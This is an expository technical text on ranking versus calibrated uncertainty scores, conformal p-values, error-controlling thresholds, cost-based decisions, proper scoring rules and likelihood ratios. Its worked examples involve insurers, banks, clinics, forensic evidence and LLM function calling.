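A quota of 100 claims fixes the workload but not the quality of the result. If a new claim form triples the classifier's errors, the staff still check only 100 claims, and more mistakes get through. With a fixed threshold, the number of checks rises on a day with many low scores. For example, the insurer could take the score that 2% of last month's claims fell below and check every new claim that scores lower. Both rules use only the order of the scores. Deciding how many checks are worth paying for takes more than the order, because the insurer has to compare the cost of a check with the expected cost of a mistake.

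*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) measures what ranking answers by uncertainty can achieve when mistakes have consequences. In function calling, a language model writes a command, such as a bank transfer, and a program executes it. The study tested eight models on requests that a system could answer by calling functions. In the hardest group of tasks, which required choosing among several functions and making several calls, 79% of the models' answers were correct. Refusing to execute the 30% of answers with the highest uncertainty raised accuracy among the rest to 86%.

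Out of 100 answers, the system would execute 70, of which about 60 would be correct. It would refuse about 19 correct answers to stop 11 wrong ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong transfer is expensive and a refusal only means asking the user to confirm, but not if every refusal loses a customer.

### Comparing scores with different scales

Order is also the only fair basis for comparing a distance with an entropy or a softmax output. The Python library scio, which began at the technology company Thales, adopts this principle in the section "Only order matters" of its documentation page *Confidence Scores*. The library assumes only that someone who trusts a prediction with a given confidence should also trust every prediction with the same or higher confidence. It ignores scale by design because most of the methods it covers have no natural scale that even an expert could confidently interpret.

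This is a sensible rule for a library that compares many kinds of score, but it leaves users to find their own threshold. scio's *Out-of-Distribution Detection* makes users responsible for this choice, which it describes as a trade-off between detections and false alarms.

Ye and colleagues reach a similar position on recalibration, the adjustment of scores after training to match observed frequencies. One of their uncertainty scores adds up the negative log-probabilities of the tokens, or pieces of text, in a function call. This sum has no upper limit, but $e^{-s}$ converts a sum $s$ into the probability that the model gave to the whole call, so higher values mean more confidence. Another score uses only the least probable token. On all the solvable tasks combined, the two scores compared as follows, with calibration error measured by a smoothed version of the ECE.

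| Score | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over all tokens | 0.76 | 0.147 |
| Least probable token | 0.72 | 0.075 |

The sum ranks better, but the single token is better calibrated. A strictly monotone recalibration could reduce both calibration errors, but the AUROCs would stay at 0.76 and 0.72. Ye and colleagues conclude that recalibration changes where to set the threshold but not which score is preferable. They are right about systems that only have to decide whether to execute a call. Their conclusion also lets them include entropy-based scores, which aren't probabilities and so have no calibration error to measure.

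Some recalibration methods don't fully preserve the order of the scores. Isotonic regression, a common method, can give different scores the same value. Histogram binning replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin, which can reorder the bins. Rescaling the logits of individual tokens before adding them up can reorder calls of different lengths.

If accuracy rises and falls as a score increases, no monotone map can calibrate that score. When models in the study estimated the probability that their own classification was right, accuracy was about 75% around a confidence of 0.2, 63% around 0.5 and 90% around 0.8, then fell again at higher confidence. Such a score also fails rank-calibration, a weaker standard that requires only that accuracy rise with confidence.

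An AUROC summarises how well a score ranks calls across all cutoffs, but a system usually uses only one. An entropy score that grouped equivalent function calls had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.76 for the sum over all tokens. On a measure of how much a system gains by rejecting 30% of calls, however, the entropy score was slightly better, with 0.43 against 0.40. For a system that will reject 30% of calls, a comparison at that level is more useful than the AUROC.

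### When the winner depends on the mix of cases

Which of two scores ranks answers better can also depend on the mix of cases. Suppose two tasks each have one correct and one wrong answer. Score A gives the correct answer 10 and the wrong one 9 in the first task, and 2 and 1 in the second, so its AUROC is 1 on each task. In a combined list, the correct answer with a score of 2 ranks below the wrong answer with a score of 9, so three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. A score B that ranks 80% of pairs correctly, whichever tasks they come from, has a lower AUROC than A on each task but a higher one on the combined list.

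Adding 8 to A's scores in the second task would bring its AUROC back to 1. This shift is not a monotone map of A's scores, because it moves the 2 above the 9. It requires knowing which task each answer came from.

*When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) looked for such reversals among 35 uncertainty scores for one language model, Stable LM 2 12B, on four question-answering tasks. In 239 pairs, the same score won on all four tasks, but in 66 of these the other score won on some mix of the tasks. Converting each score to a rank within its task, using a separate part of the data, removed all 66 reversals.

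The number of reversals depends on how the researchers marked the answers. On one task, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference text exactly. Movahhedrad and colleagues first found 62 reversals on a separate part of the data, and only 13 of them recurred under all three ways of marking. Confidence scores for an image classifier were more stable. In 15 of 18 comparisons on distorted photographs, the same score did better in all four families of distortion, and it also did better for every mix of those families on a separate set of images.

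Published rankings of detectors, such as those from the FD-Shifts benchmark, apply to the mix of cases in the test. A user whose cases have a different mix should repeat the comparison on those cases.

### A guarantee from ranks

Users of scio, which leaves the threshold to them, can also set it from the order of the scores if they have a reference set of normal cases. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies a way of turning any score into a number with a known false-alarm rate.

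Suppose a bank has $n$ transactions that it knows to be legitimate and that it didn't use to train its fraud detector. It scores a new transaction and counts how many reference scores are at least as extreme, which means at least as far towards the unusual end of the scale. The conformal p-value of the new transaction is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of reference scores at least as extreme}}{n+1}.$$

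If 4 of 999 reference transactions are at least as extreme as the new one, then $p = (4+1)/(999+1) = 0.005$. The false-alarm guarantee follows in four steps.

1. Suppose that the new transaction is also normal. The $n+1$ scores are then exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely.
2. If there are no ties, the new score is therefore equally likely to be the most extreme, the second most extreme, and so on down to the least extreme of the $n+1$ scores.
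3. The p-value is this rank divided by $n+1$. It takes each of the values $\frac{1}{n+1}, \frac{2}{n+1}, \dots, 1$ with the same probability.
4. If the bank raises an alarm whenever $p \le \alpha$, the chance of an alarm on a normal transaction is

$$P(p \le \alpha) = \frac{\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\lfloor \cdot \rfloor$ means rounding down to a whole number.

Ties can only make the p-value larger, so the limit still holds. With 999 reference cases and a cutoff of 0.005, the false-alarm rate is exactly 0.5%. With only 99 reference cases, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, so the same cutoff would never raise an alarm.

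The derivation assumes nothing about the scale of the score or how the detector produces it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proves that applying any strictly increasing function to the scores leaves a p-value of the same form unchanged, because the formula only counts comparisons between scores. Even a random score would satisfy the guarantee, but it would be useless because it would raise alarms on 0.5% of frauds, the same rate as for normal transactions. The guarantee limits false alarms, while the number of frauds the bank catches depends on how well the score ranks frauds against normal transactions.

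### Why the p-value is not the chance of being normal

The guarantee for a conformal p-value concerns how often normal transactions get a p-value that low. Although a conformal p-value always lies between zero and one, $p = 0.005$ does not mean that the transaction has a 0.5% chance of being normal. That chance also depends on the base rate, the share of anomalies among all transactions.

Suppose that 0.1% of transactions are anomalous and that the detector catches 80% of these at a cutoff of 0.005. Out of a million transactions, the expected numbers are:

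| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomalous | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Normal | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,795 | 994,205 | 1,000,000 |

Only 800 of the 5,795 alarms are real, or about 14%. The other 86% are normal transactions, although each has a p-value of 0.005 or less.

An alarm is still strong evidence of an anomaly. It is 160 times as probable for an anomalous transaction as for a normal one (0.8 against 0.005), which adds 22 decibels on Jaynes's scale. But the odds of an anomaly start at 1 to 999 (−30 decibels), so an alarm raises them only to about 1 to 6 (−8 decibels). If 10% of transactions were anomalous, about 95% of the alarms from the same detector with the same cutoff would be correct.

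### Limiting the share of false alarms

A bank that has to investigate every alarm may care more about the share of alarms that are false than about the share of normal transactions that trigger one. Ranks can also limit the share of alarms that are false, if the bank handles transactions in batches. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values in a batch from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $\alpha k/m$. The bank then raises an alarm on the transactions with the $k$ smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that with conformal p-values the expected share of alarms that are false is at most $\alpha$.

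The procedure can be very cautious. For a batch of 1,000 transactions and a limit of 10%, it flags $k$ transactions only if the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $k/10{,}000$. With 999 reference cases no p-value is below 0.001, so the bank gets either no alarms or at least ten. Ten transactions are enough to raise alarms if each is more extreme than the whole reference set and so has a p-value of 0.001. Twenty are enough if each has a p-value of 0.002 or less. If only about one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent, a batch will rarely contain that many frauds. With 9,999 reference cases, a single transaction more extreme than all of them would be enough.

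The p-values in a batch aren't independent, because they all depend on the same reference set. If the reference cases happen to look more normal than usual, every new transaction gets a lower p-value. Bates and colleagues show that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid despite this dependence, but that Fisher's method, which combines the p-values to test whether a batch contains any anomalies, does not. When the batch is three times as large as the reference set and both are large, a Fisher test that is meant to raise a false alarm on 5% of normal batches does so on 20.5%.

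### Limiting errors with labelled cases

With labelled cases, a user can also limit the classifier's mistakes. Carlevaro, Narteni and colleagues (2024) do this in *A probabilistic scaling approach to conformal predictions in binary image classification* for a classifier that clears images as safe. Suppose the user wants to be 95% sure that at most 5% of all images are unsafe but cleared. The method needs 448 labelled calibration images, kept aside for setting the threshold. The user ranks the unsafe ones by the classifier's safety score, sets the threshold at the twelfth-highest score, and clears only images that score higher.

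The 5% limit is a share of all images, so if the system clears only a tenth of them, half of the cleared images could be unsafe without breaking the guarantee. Users of selective classification usually want a limit on the error rate among the predictions they accept, which is harder to guarantee.

An obvious method is to pick the loosest threshold at which at most, say, 20% of accepted calibration cases are wrong. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, explain how this can go wrong. If each accepted correct answer counts as −0.2 and each accepted wrong answer as +0.8, the observed error rate is at most 20% when the total is zero or less.

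In the table of ten predictions in the first section, the total is −0.4 after two predictions. It rises to +0.4 after the third, which is wrong, and falls back to 0 after the fifth, so a threshold that accepts three predictions fails the test but a looser one that accepts five passes. Because the total goes up and down, a threshold can pass by luck, and a method that searches all thresholds for the loosest one that passes may choose one that was lucky.

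An earlier method, LEC, required a total of −1 or less as a safety margin and then chose the loosest threshold that passed. Wang and colleagues constructed an artificial population for which LEC, with 25 calibration cases and a target error rate of 0.20, has an exact error rate of 0.208. The excess is small, but it shows that LEC does not guarantee the target for every population.

Their own method starts from an anchor, a threshold whose error rate is shown on separate labelled data to be safely below the target. It can then accept answers beyond the anchor, but only up to a limited number of calibration scores, so that the anchor's margin below the target covers the possible extra errors. For a target error rate of 20%, the table gives the percentage of answers kept and, after the slash, the percentage of kept answers that were wrong.

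| Test and language model | LEC | Anchor alone | Anchor with extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0 / 16.0 | 67.3 / 5.4 | 77.5 / 7.8 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8 / 20.2 | 37.2 / 9.9 | 39.0 / 10.4 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.7 / 19.9 | 0.4 / 12.2 | 0.4 / 12.2 |

On CommonsenseQA, the model was wrong on about 16% of questions when it answered nearly all of them, so it could have met the error target without a threshold. The guaranteed method still kept only 77.5% of its answers. Much of this loss came from choosing the anchor with the largest safety margin. When Wang and colleagues used the loosest anchor that passed, they kept almost every answer. The margins were much smaller on TriviaQA, and the smaller model kept almost none of its answers. Poor ranking doesn't explain the difference between the tests, because their AUROCs overlapped, at roughly 0.79 to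 0.85.

An older method called Learn then Test starts by assuming that a threshold's true error rate is above the target. It approves the threshold only if the calibration data contain so few errors that this would be very unlikely under that assumption. Suppose a user fixes one threshold in advance and it accepts 100 calibration answers. The user can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 20% only if at most 13 of those answers are wrong. If the true rate were 20%, 13 or fewer errors would occur about 5% of the time, and 14 or fewer about 8%.

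In the comparisons by Wang and colleagues, Learn then Test kept more answers than the anchor with extension in 51 of 60 settings. Its guarantee also applies to the particular threshold the user gets, whereas Wang and colleagues' guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. On this evidence, Learn then Test is the better choice for most users.

### What the guarantees leave out

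The false-alarm guarantee for conformal p-values also holds only on average over possible reference sets, and a bank has just one. With 999 reference cases and a cutoff of 0.005, the actual false-alarm rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters 5 and 995, which has a mean of 0.5%. About two thirds of reference sets give a rate between 0.3% and 0.7%, but about 3% give a rate above 1%, twice the intended rate. The bank would keep that rate for as long as it used the same set.

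Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of reference sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 reference cases, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the bank catches fewer anomalies. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) makes the same point about error limits for language models. If a limit holds only on average over calibration sets, the error rate in a particular test can exceed it without contradicting the theory.

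The guarantees also depend on new cases being like the old ones. If the bank starts operating in a country where people shop differently, ordinary purchases there may look extreme next to its reference set. The new scores are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, so the first step of the derivation fails.

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) counted how often thresholds for language models exceeded their error targets on shifted data, with 27 tests at each target. A standard conformal method, which isn't guaranteed to limit this kind of error, exceeded a 5% target in 13 tests, a 10% target in 9 and a 20% target in 7. Learn then Test, used with the paper's own risk score, exceeded the same targets in 6, 3 and 3 tests. It did better partly because it was stricter. At the 10% target it accepted 56% of cases, while the conformal method accepted 74%. The two methods also used different scores, so the threshold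 rule may not explain the whole difference.

When a shift changes only the mix of inputs, weighting the calibration cases by how common each kind has become restores the guarantee, as *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes in its review of such methods. This works only if the weights are right, and the user usually has to estimate them. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* bounds how much a shift can raise the average risk, but the bound depends on how much the rate of confident errors differs between old and new data, and measuring that difference requires labelled cases from the new data.

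Even when nothing shifts, a guarantee for a group doesn't give the risk of any one case in it. Suppose a system accepts scans with an overall error rate of 5%. Nine in ten of the accepted scans might come from a modern machine, with an error rate of 1%, and the rest from an old one, with an error rate of 41%. The average is still 5%, but a patient scanned on the old machine faces a risk about eight times as high. The hospital could set a separate threshold for each machine, but it would need enough labelled scans from both, because a guarantee based on few cases is too weak to be informative.

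## Decisions that need a probability

The insurer in the previous section could find its 100 least certain claims by sorting them, but sorting doesn't show whether 100 checks a day is too many or too few. Suppose a check costs $15 and always catches a mistake, and an uncaught mistake costs $300. A check is then worth making if the chance of a mistake is above 15/300, or 5%. To use this rule, the insurer needs scores that match observed frequencies.

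### From costs to a threshold

The same reasoning gives a threshold for any choice between two actions. Suppose a classifier gives a patient a probability $p$ of having a disease, and a clinic must decide whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy on a healthy patient is a false alarm, with cost $c_{\text{FA}}$. Sending a sick patient home is a miss, with cost $c_{\text{miss}}$. Correct decisions cost nothing. On average, the biopsy costs $(1-p)\,c_{\text{FA}}$ and sending the patient home costs $p\,c_{\text{miss}}$, so the biopsy is the cheaper choice if

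$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{FA}} < p\,c_{\text{miss}}, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{c_{\text{FA}}}{c_{\text{FA}} + c_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the clinic should order a biopsy when the probability is above 1/21, or about 0.048. At a probability of 5%, 19 in 20 biopsies find nothing, but the twentieth prevents slightly more harm than the other 19 cause.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, extended this to cases in which correct decisions also have costs or benefits. In one example, a bank decides whether to approve a card payment of $x$ dollars. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth 20 dollars, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs 20 dollars, because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraud loses $x$, and approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of $x$. Comparing the expected benefits,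 the bank should refuse if the probability of fraud is above

$$\frac{20 + 0.02x}{40 + 1.02x}.$$

This threshold is 0.40 for a payment of 10 dollars, 0.15 for 100 dollars and 0.04 for 1,000 dollars. The bank should approve a 10-dollar payment with a 30% chance of fraud and refuse a 1,000-dollar payment with a 5% chance. No single threshold gives both decisions, whatever the scale of the score.

Elkan also warned against measuring costs from different baselines. A well-known German loan dataset came with a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer, 5 for lending to a bad one, and 0 for the two correct decisions. But a refused customer brings the bank the same cash flow whether good or bad, so both refusals should have the same cost. Elkan was right that the table misstates the bank's gains. The error doesn't change the decisions, though, because they depend only on the difference in cost between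 lending and refusing for each kind of customer. The corrected table, with 0 for every refusal and a gain of 1 for a good loan, gives the same threshold of 1/6.

### When to refer a case

Sometimes there is a third option, which is to refer the case to a person. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), the IBM researcher C. K. Chow described the best rule for doing so when all errors are equally costly. With $p_{\max}$ the probability of the most likely class, accepting the prediction costs $(1-p_{\max})\,c_{\text{error}}$ on average. The system should therefore refer the case if

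$$p_{\max} < 1 - \frac{c_{\text{referral}}}{c_{\text{error}}}.$$

For the insurer this gives $1 - 15/300 = 0.95$, the same rule as before.

Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rate. Near the insurer's threshold, a claim has a 5% chance of being wrong. If a slightly stricter rule sends another 1% of all claims to the staff, the share of claims that are both accepted and wrong falls by about 0.05 percentage points. The insurer can work this out from the scores without checking any claims, provided the scores are calibrated.

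*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) notes that the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the best score for Chow's rule if a network's softmax outputs equal the true class probabilities. Cattelan and Silva tested 84 image classifiers, and for many the MSP fell well short of this ideal. Using the MSP, one network, EfficientNet-V2-XL, never got its error rate below 5%, however many predictions it rejected. With a different score computed from the same logits, it reached 2% while accepting 55% of the images.

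Even a perfectly calibrated MSP is not enough to choose an action when some errors are worse than others. Suppose that a clinic assigns a loss of 1 to a false alarm, 20 to a miss and 0.5 to a referral to a specialist. Referral then has the lowest expected loss whenever the probability of disease is between 0.025 and 0.5. A patient with a 3% chance of disease should therefore see the specialist, although the MSP is 0.97, while a patient with a 60% chance should go straight to biopsy, although the MSP is only 0.6. A rule that refers the cases with the lowest MSP would refer the second patient before the first, so the clinic needs the probability of disease itself.

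### Searching for a threshold

An unnormalised score can't go into any of these formulas. Instead, the user has to try different thresholds on labelled cases and keep the one with the lowest total loss. In the invented example below, a classifier has scored 1,000 patients, of whom 132 are sick. The last column gives a second score that lies between zero and one and ranks the groups in the same order. This second score is overconfident because its log-odds are twice as large as they should be.

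| Raw score | Patients | Sick | Share sick | Overconfident score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 12 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 8 to 12 | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 4 to 8 | 200 | 16 | 0.08 | 0.0075 |
| Below 4 | 600 | 6 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

If a miss counts as much as a false alarm, the best threshold on the raw score is 12. The clinic then orders 20 unnecessary biopsies and misses 52 sick patients, for a total of 72 errors. If a miss counts 5 times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold is 8, and if it counts 20 times as much, the best threshold is 4. The clinic can reuse its labelled cases, but it must search for the best threshold again each time the relative weight of the errors changes. A bank with a raw fraud score would need a separate search for every size of payment.

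With the column of shares, the clinic doesn't need the search, because it can compare 0.80, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.01 with the threshold from the formula. But filling in that column converts the raw score into a probability.

The overconfident score seems usable in the formula because of its range. The next table compares the loss from using it with the loss from using the true shares.

| Cost of a miss | Threshold from the formula | Total cost, true shares | Total cost, overconfident score |
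|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 72 | 72 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 200 | 280 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 394 | 530 |

At equal costs the overconfidence is harmless, because doubling the log-odds never moves a patient across the 0.5 threshold. When a miss costs 20 and a false alarm costs 1, the threshold falls to 0.048, and the clinic wrongly sends the third group home because the classifier gives them a probability of 0.0075. This avoids 184 false alarms, which would have cost 184, but misses 16 more sick patients, which costs 320. The miscalibration therefore adds 136, or 35%, to the total cost.

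### Proper scoring rules

The raw score, the true shares and the overconfident score all have an AUROC of 0.92, so the AUROC can't reveal this problem. A scoring rule can, because it compares each stated probability with what happened and assigns a penalty. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by stating the probability they believe.

The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, is proper. If an event has probability $p$ and the forecaster states $q$, the expected penalty is

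$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if $q = p$. The absolute difference is not a proper score. For an event with a probability of 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected difference of 0.42, but stating 1 gives only 0.30, so a forecaster gets a better score by exaggerating.

The logarithmic score, the other common proper rule, gives a penalty of minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.0001 gets a penalty of 9.2 if it happens, while the Brier penalty can't exceed 1.

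*Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) explains that a proper scoring rule measures the loss a user incurs by making the best decision based on the stated probability.

1. Let a false alarm cost $t$ and a miss cost $1-t$, so that the threshold from the formula is exactly $t$.
2. If a patient with a stated probability of $q$ is sick, the clinic misses the disease whenever $t$ is above $q$. Adding up the cost over all such thresholds gives $\int_q^1 (1-t)\,dt = (1-q)^2/2$.
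3. If the patient is healthy, the clinic raises a false alarm whenever $t$ is below $q$, and the total is $\int_0^q t\,dt = q^2/2$.

The Brier penalty is twice these totals, so it measures the cost of acting on the forecast, averaged over all thresholds with equal weight. The logarithmic score gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, where one kind of error is much worse than the other. Neither rule works on a raw score of 14, because a threshold from the cost formula has no meaning on that scale.

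For the 1,000 patients, the measures compare as follows. The last row is a forecast that gives every patient the base rate of 0.132.

| Forecast | AUROC | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True shares | 0.92 | 0.058 | 0.200 |
| Overconfident score | 0.92 | 0.063 | 0.264 |
| 0.132 for everyone | 0.50 | 0.115 | 0.390 |

The constant forecast, like the unvarying rain forecast in the first section, is calibrated but uninformative. The overconfident score is worse calibrated but scores much better under both scoring rules. Ferrer and Ramos use this kind of example to argue that calibration measures such as the ECE should not be used to judge the quality of a classifier's probabilities. They would keep these measures for development, to show how much recalibration could help. Here, perfect recalibration would improve the Brier score from 0.063 to 0.058.

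Ferrer and Ramos's case against relying on the ECE is convincing, but a better average over all thresholds doesn't guarantee better decisions at every one. Suppose a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, which makes the threshold 1/101, or 0.0099. A clinic that uses the constant forecast orders a biopsy for everyone, at a cost of 868. A clinic that uses the overconfident score still orders biopsies for only the first two groups, at a cost of 2,290. Users who know their costs should compare classifiers at those costs. This fits Ferrer and Ramos's framework, because the average decision cost at fixed costs is also a proper scoring rule. The Brier and logarithmic scores are more useful when costs vary or are still unknown.

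### The base rate inside a probability

A calibrated probability has one serious disadvantage, which is that it depends on how common the disease was among the patients in the calibration data. Bayes' rule in odds form separates the two parts. With $b$ for the base rate and LR for the likelihood ratio of the patient's evidence,

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{LR} \times \frac{b}{1-b}.$$

Suppose the clinic moves the classifier to a population with a different base rate, $b'$. If sick patients there produce the same kinds of scans as sick patients in the old population, and healthy patients do too, the likelihood ratio stays the same. Dividing out the old base rate and putting in the new one gives the corrected probability $p'$:

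$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}.$$

Suppose a classifier calibrated where 10% of patients are sick gives a scan a probability of 0.9. The odds are 9 and the base-rate odds are 1/9, so the likelihood ratio is 81. Where only 0.1% of patients are sick, the base-rate odds are 1/999, so the same scan has odds of 81/999, or 0.081, and a probability of about 0.075. If a miss is as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the clinic should now send the patient home. If a miss is 20 times as bad, it should still order the biopsy, because 0.075 is above the threshold of 0.048.

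Elkan proved an equivalent formula and pointed out that it allows a classifier trained on one population to work on another. The formula is also useful when developers have deliberately changed the mix of training cases. If half of the training cases were sick, an output of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of only 0.5 where 10% of patients are sick. In 2001 many researchers changed the mix to account for unequal costs. If a miss was 20 times as costly as a false alarm, they could keep one in 20 of the healthy cases and leave the threshold at 0.5. Elkan advised against this because it had little effect on the standard learning methods of the time. He recommended training on the original data and applying the cost formula to the resulting probabilities.

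The best threshold for a raw score also depends on the base rate, even though the score contains no explicit base rate. If only 0.1% of patients are sick, the share of sick patients in the top group of the table falls from 80% to about 2.6%. If a missed case is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the clinic should then order no biopsies, but its old threshold of 4 would send almost a third of healthy patients for a biopsy. The clinic can correct a probability with arithmetic if it knows the old and new base rates. To reset a raw threshold by trial, it needs new labelled cases, and it would have to examine about 1,000 patients to find each sick one.

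The correction fails if the patients themselves differ. A screening programme finds earlier and milder disease than a hospital does, so its sick patients show less obvious signs of disease on their scans. The likelihood ratio is then no longer 81, and changing the base rate doesn't correct for that.

### Reporting the likelihood ratio

The same voice detector might unlock a phone, where the speaker is usually the owner, or search thousands of recordings for one suspect. The base rates and the consequences of errors differ so much that no single probability suits both uses. *Application-independent evaluation of speaker detection* (Brümmer and du Preez, 2006) proposed judging detectors on log-likelihood ratios instead, which leave the user to supply the base rate and decide how serious each kind of error is.

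The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) is what remains of the log-odds after subtracting the base rate:

$$\text{LLR} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

For the patient with a probability of 0.9 and a base rate of 10%, the LLR is $2.20 + 2.20$, or about 4.39, the natural logarithm of 81. Good called this quantity the weight of evidence. It has no upper or lower limit, but a calibrated LLR has an exact meaning that anyone with labelled cases can test. A score of 4.39 should be 81 times as common among positive cases as among negative ones.

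Combining the cost formula with Bayes' rule gives the threshold for any user. The user should act if

$$\text{LLR} > \ln\left(\frac{c_{\text{FA}}}{c_{\text{miss}}} \times \frac{1-b}{b}\right).$$

The table applies this rule to the patient with an LLR of 4.39. A false alarm costs 1 throughout.

| Base rate | Cost of a miss | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | −0.80 | Act |
| 10% | 1 | 2.20 | Act |
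| 0.1% | 20 | 3.91 | Act |
| 0.1% | 1 | 6.91 | Don't act |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has run tests of speaker recognition since 1996, adopted this approach. For its 2012 test, NIST required a log-likelihood ratio for every recording and stopped collecting yes-or-no decisions, since it could derive them by comparing each ratio with a threshold. NIST (2021) set equal costs for misses and false alarms and base rates of 1% and 5%, which give thresholds of 4.60 and 2.94. It applied both thresholds to the same scores and averaged the resulting costs. It also calculated the lowest cost that any threshold could have achieved. A detector that ranks recordings well but produces badly calibrated ratios has a low minimum cost but a high actual cost.

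Brümmer and du Preez's own measure covers a whole range of costs and base rates instead of two settings:

$$C_{\text{llr}} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\,\underset{\text{same speaker}}{\text{mean}} \log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1}{\text{LR}}\right) + \underset{\text{different speaker}}{\text{mean}} \log_2(1+\text{LR})\right]$$

This is the logarithmic score, in bits, for a user who starts at even odds. Lower values are better, and a detector that always reports a ratio of 1 provides no information and scores 1. Brümmer and du Preez show that the measure splits into one part for how well the detector separates speakers and another for its calibration.

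### Evidence in court

Forensic scientists have an additional reason to report likelihood ratios, since a court decides on guilt from all the evidence and a laboratory sees only part of it. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes' *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015) bases evaluation on the likelihood ratio in every forensic discipline. Experts should report how probable their findings are under each side's account, not how probable each account is given the findings. Confusing the two is called the prosecutor's fallacy. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), which applies in England and Wales, suggests a standard paragraph warning readers of expert reports against it. ISO's international standard *Forensic sciences* (2025) also includes likelihood ratios among the types of opinion an expert can give.

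An example in *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* shows why the warning is necessary. Suppose the marks on a bullet are 10,000 times as probable if a particular gun fired it as if another gun did. If a database search picked out that gun from 100,000, all equally likely at the start, the odds that it fired the bullet are only about 1 to 10. If a witness had already narrowed the list to two guns, the same ratio would give odds of 10,000 to 1.

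Likelihood ratios also need calibration, and forensic practitioners have not always calibrated them. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* found that the ratios measured for face comparisons were modest compared with those on the verbal scales in use, which translate ratios into phrases about the strength of support. Organisations had adopted those scales without published validation studies. The article suggests that DNA evidence, which produces extremely high ratios, influenced the design of the scales.

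Even a well-calibrated likelihood ratio depends on which two claims it compares. ENFSI describes a suspect with a victim's DNA on his hands who says it came from ordinary social contact. The ratio for whether the DNA is the victim's may be enormous, but nobody disputes whose DNA it is, and a court could mistake the number for strong evidence of an assault. In speaker recognition, if a recording is clearly of a man, comparing a male suspect with men in general gives about half the ratio that comparing him with all adults does. A likelihood ratio leaves out the base rate of the positive class but still depends on who makes up the negative class.

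### Combining detectors

A bank might run two fraud detectors on the same payment. If their outputs are independent among frauds and also among legitimate payments, the likelihood ratios multiply and the LLRs add. Suppose 0.1% of payments are fraudulent and the detectors output ratios of 81 and 30. Used alone, the first ratio gives a fraud probability of 0.075 and the second gives 0.029. The combined ratio is 2,430, so the odds of fraud are 2,430 to 999 and the probability is 0.71.

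Combining the two probabilities directly is riskier. Multiplying their odds, 0.081 and 0.030, gives odds of 0.0024, which makes the payment look safer than either detector suggested, even though both found strong signs of fraud. This happens because each probability already includes the base rate, so multiplying the odds counts it twice. An LLR doesn't include the base rate, so the bank can add any number of them and then apply the base rate once.

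Dependence between the detectors causes a different error. Suppose each detector flags 80% of frauds and 5% of legitimate payments, so one flag has a likelihood ratio of 16. If the detectors were independent, both would flag 64% of frauds and 0.25% of legitimate payments, giving two flags a ratio of 256. But if developers trained both on the same data, the same unusual purchases may mislead both. Suppose both flag 75% of frauds and 4% of legitimate payments. The true ratio for two flags is then $0.75/0.04$, or about 19, so the second flag adds almost no evidence. If 1% of payments are fraudulent, a bank that multiplies the two ratios calculates a 0.72 probability of fraud for a payment with two flags, but only 16% of such payments are frauds.

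Dependence can also make joint evidence stronger than the product. If the two detectors tend to make mistakes on different legitimate payments, they will rarely both flag the same one, and the ratio for two flags will be higher than 256. The bank can't tell which case applies by examining each detector separately. It has to count how often both detectors flag the same payment among known frauds and among known legitimate payments.

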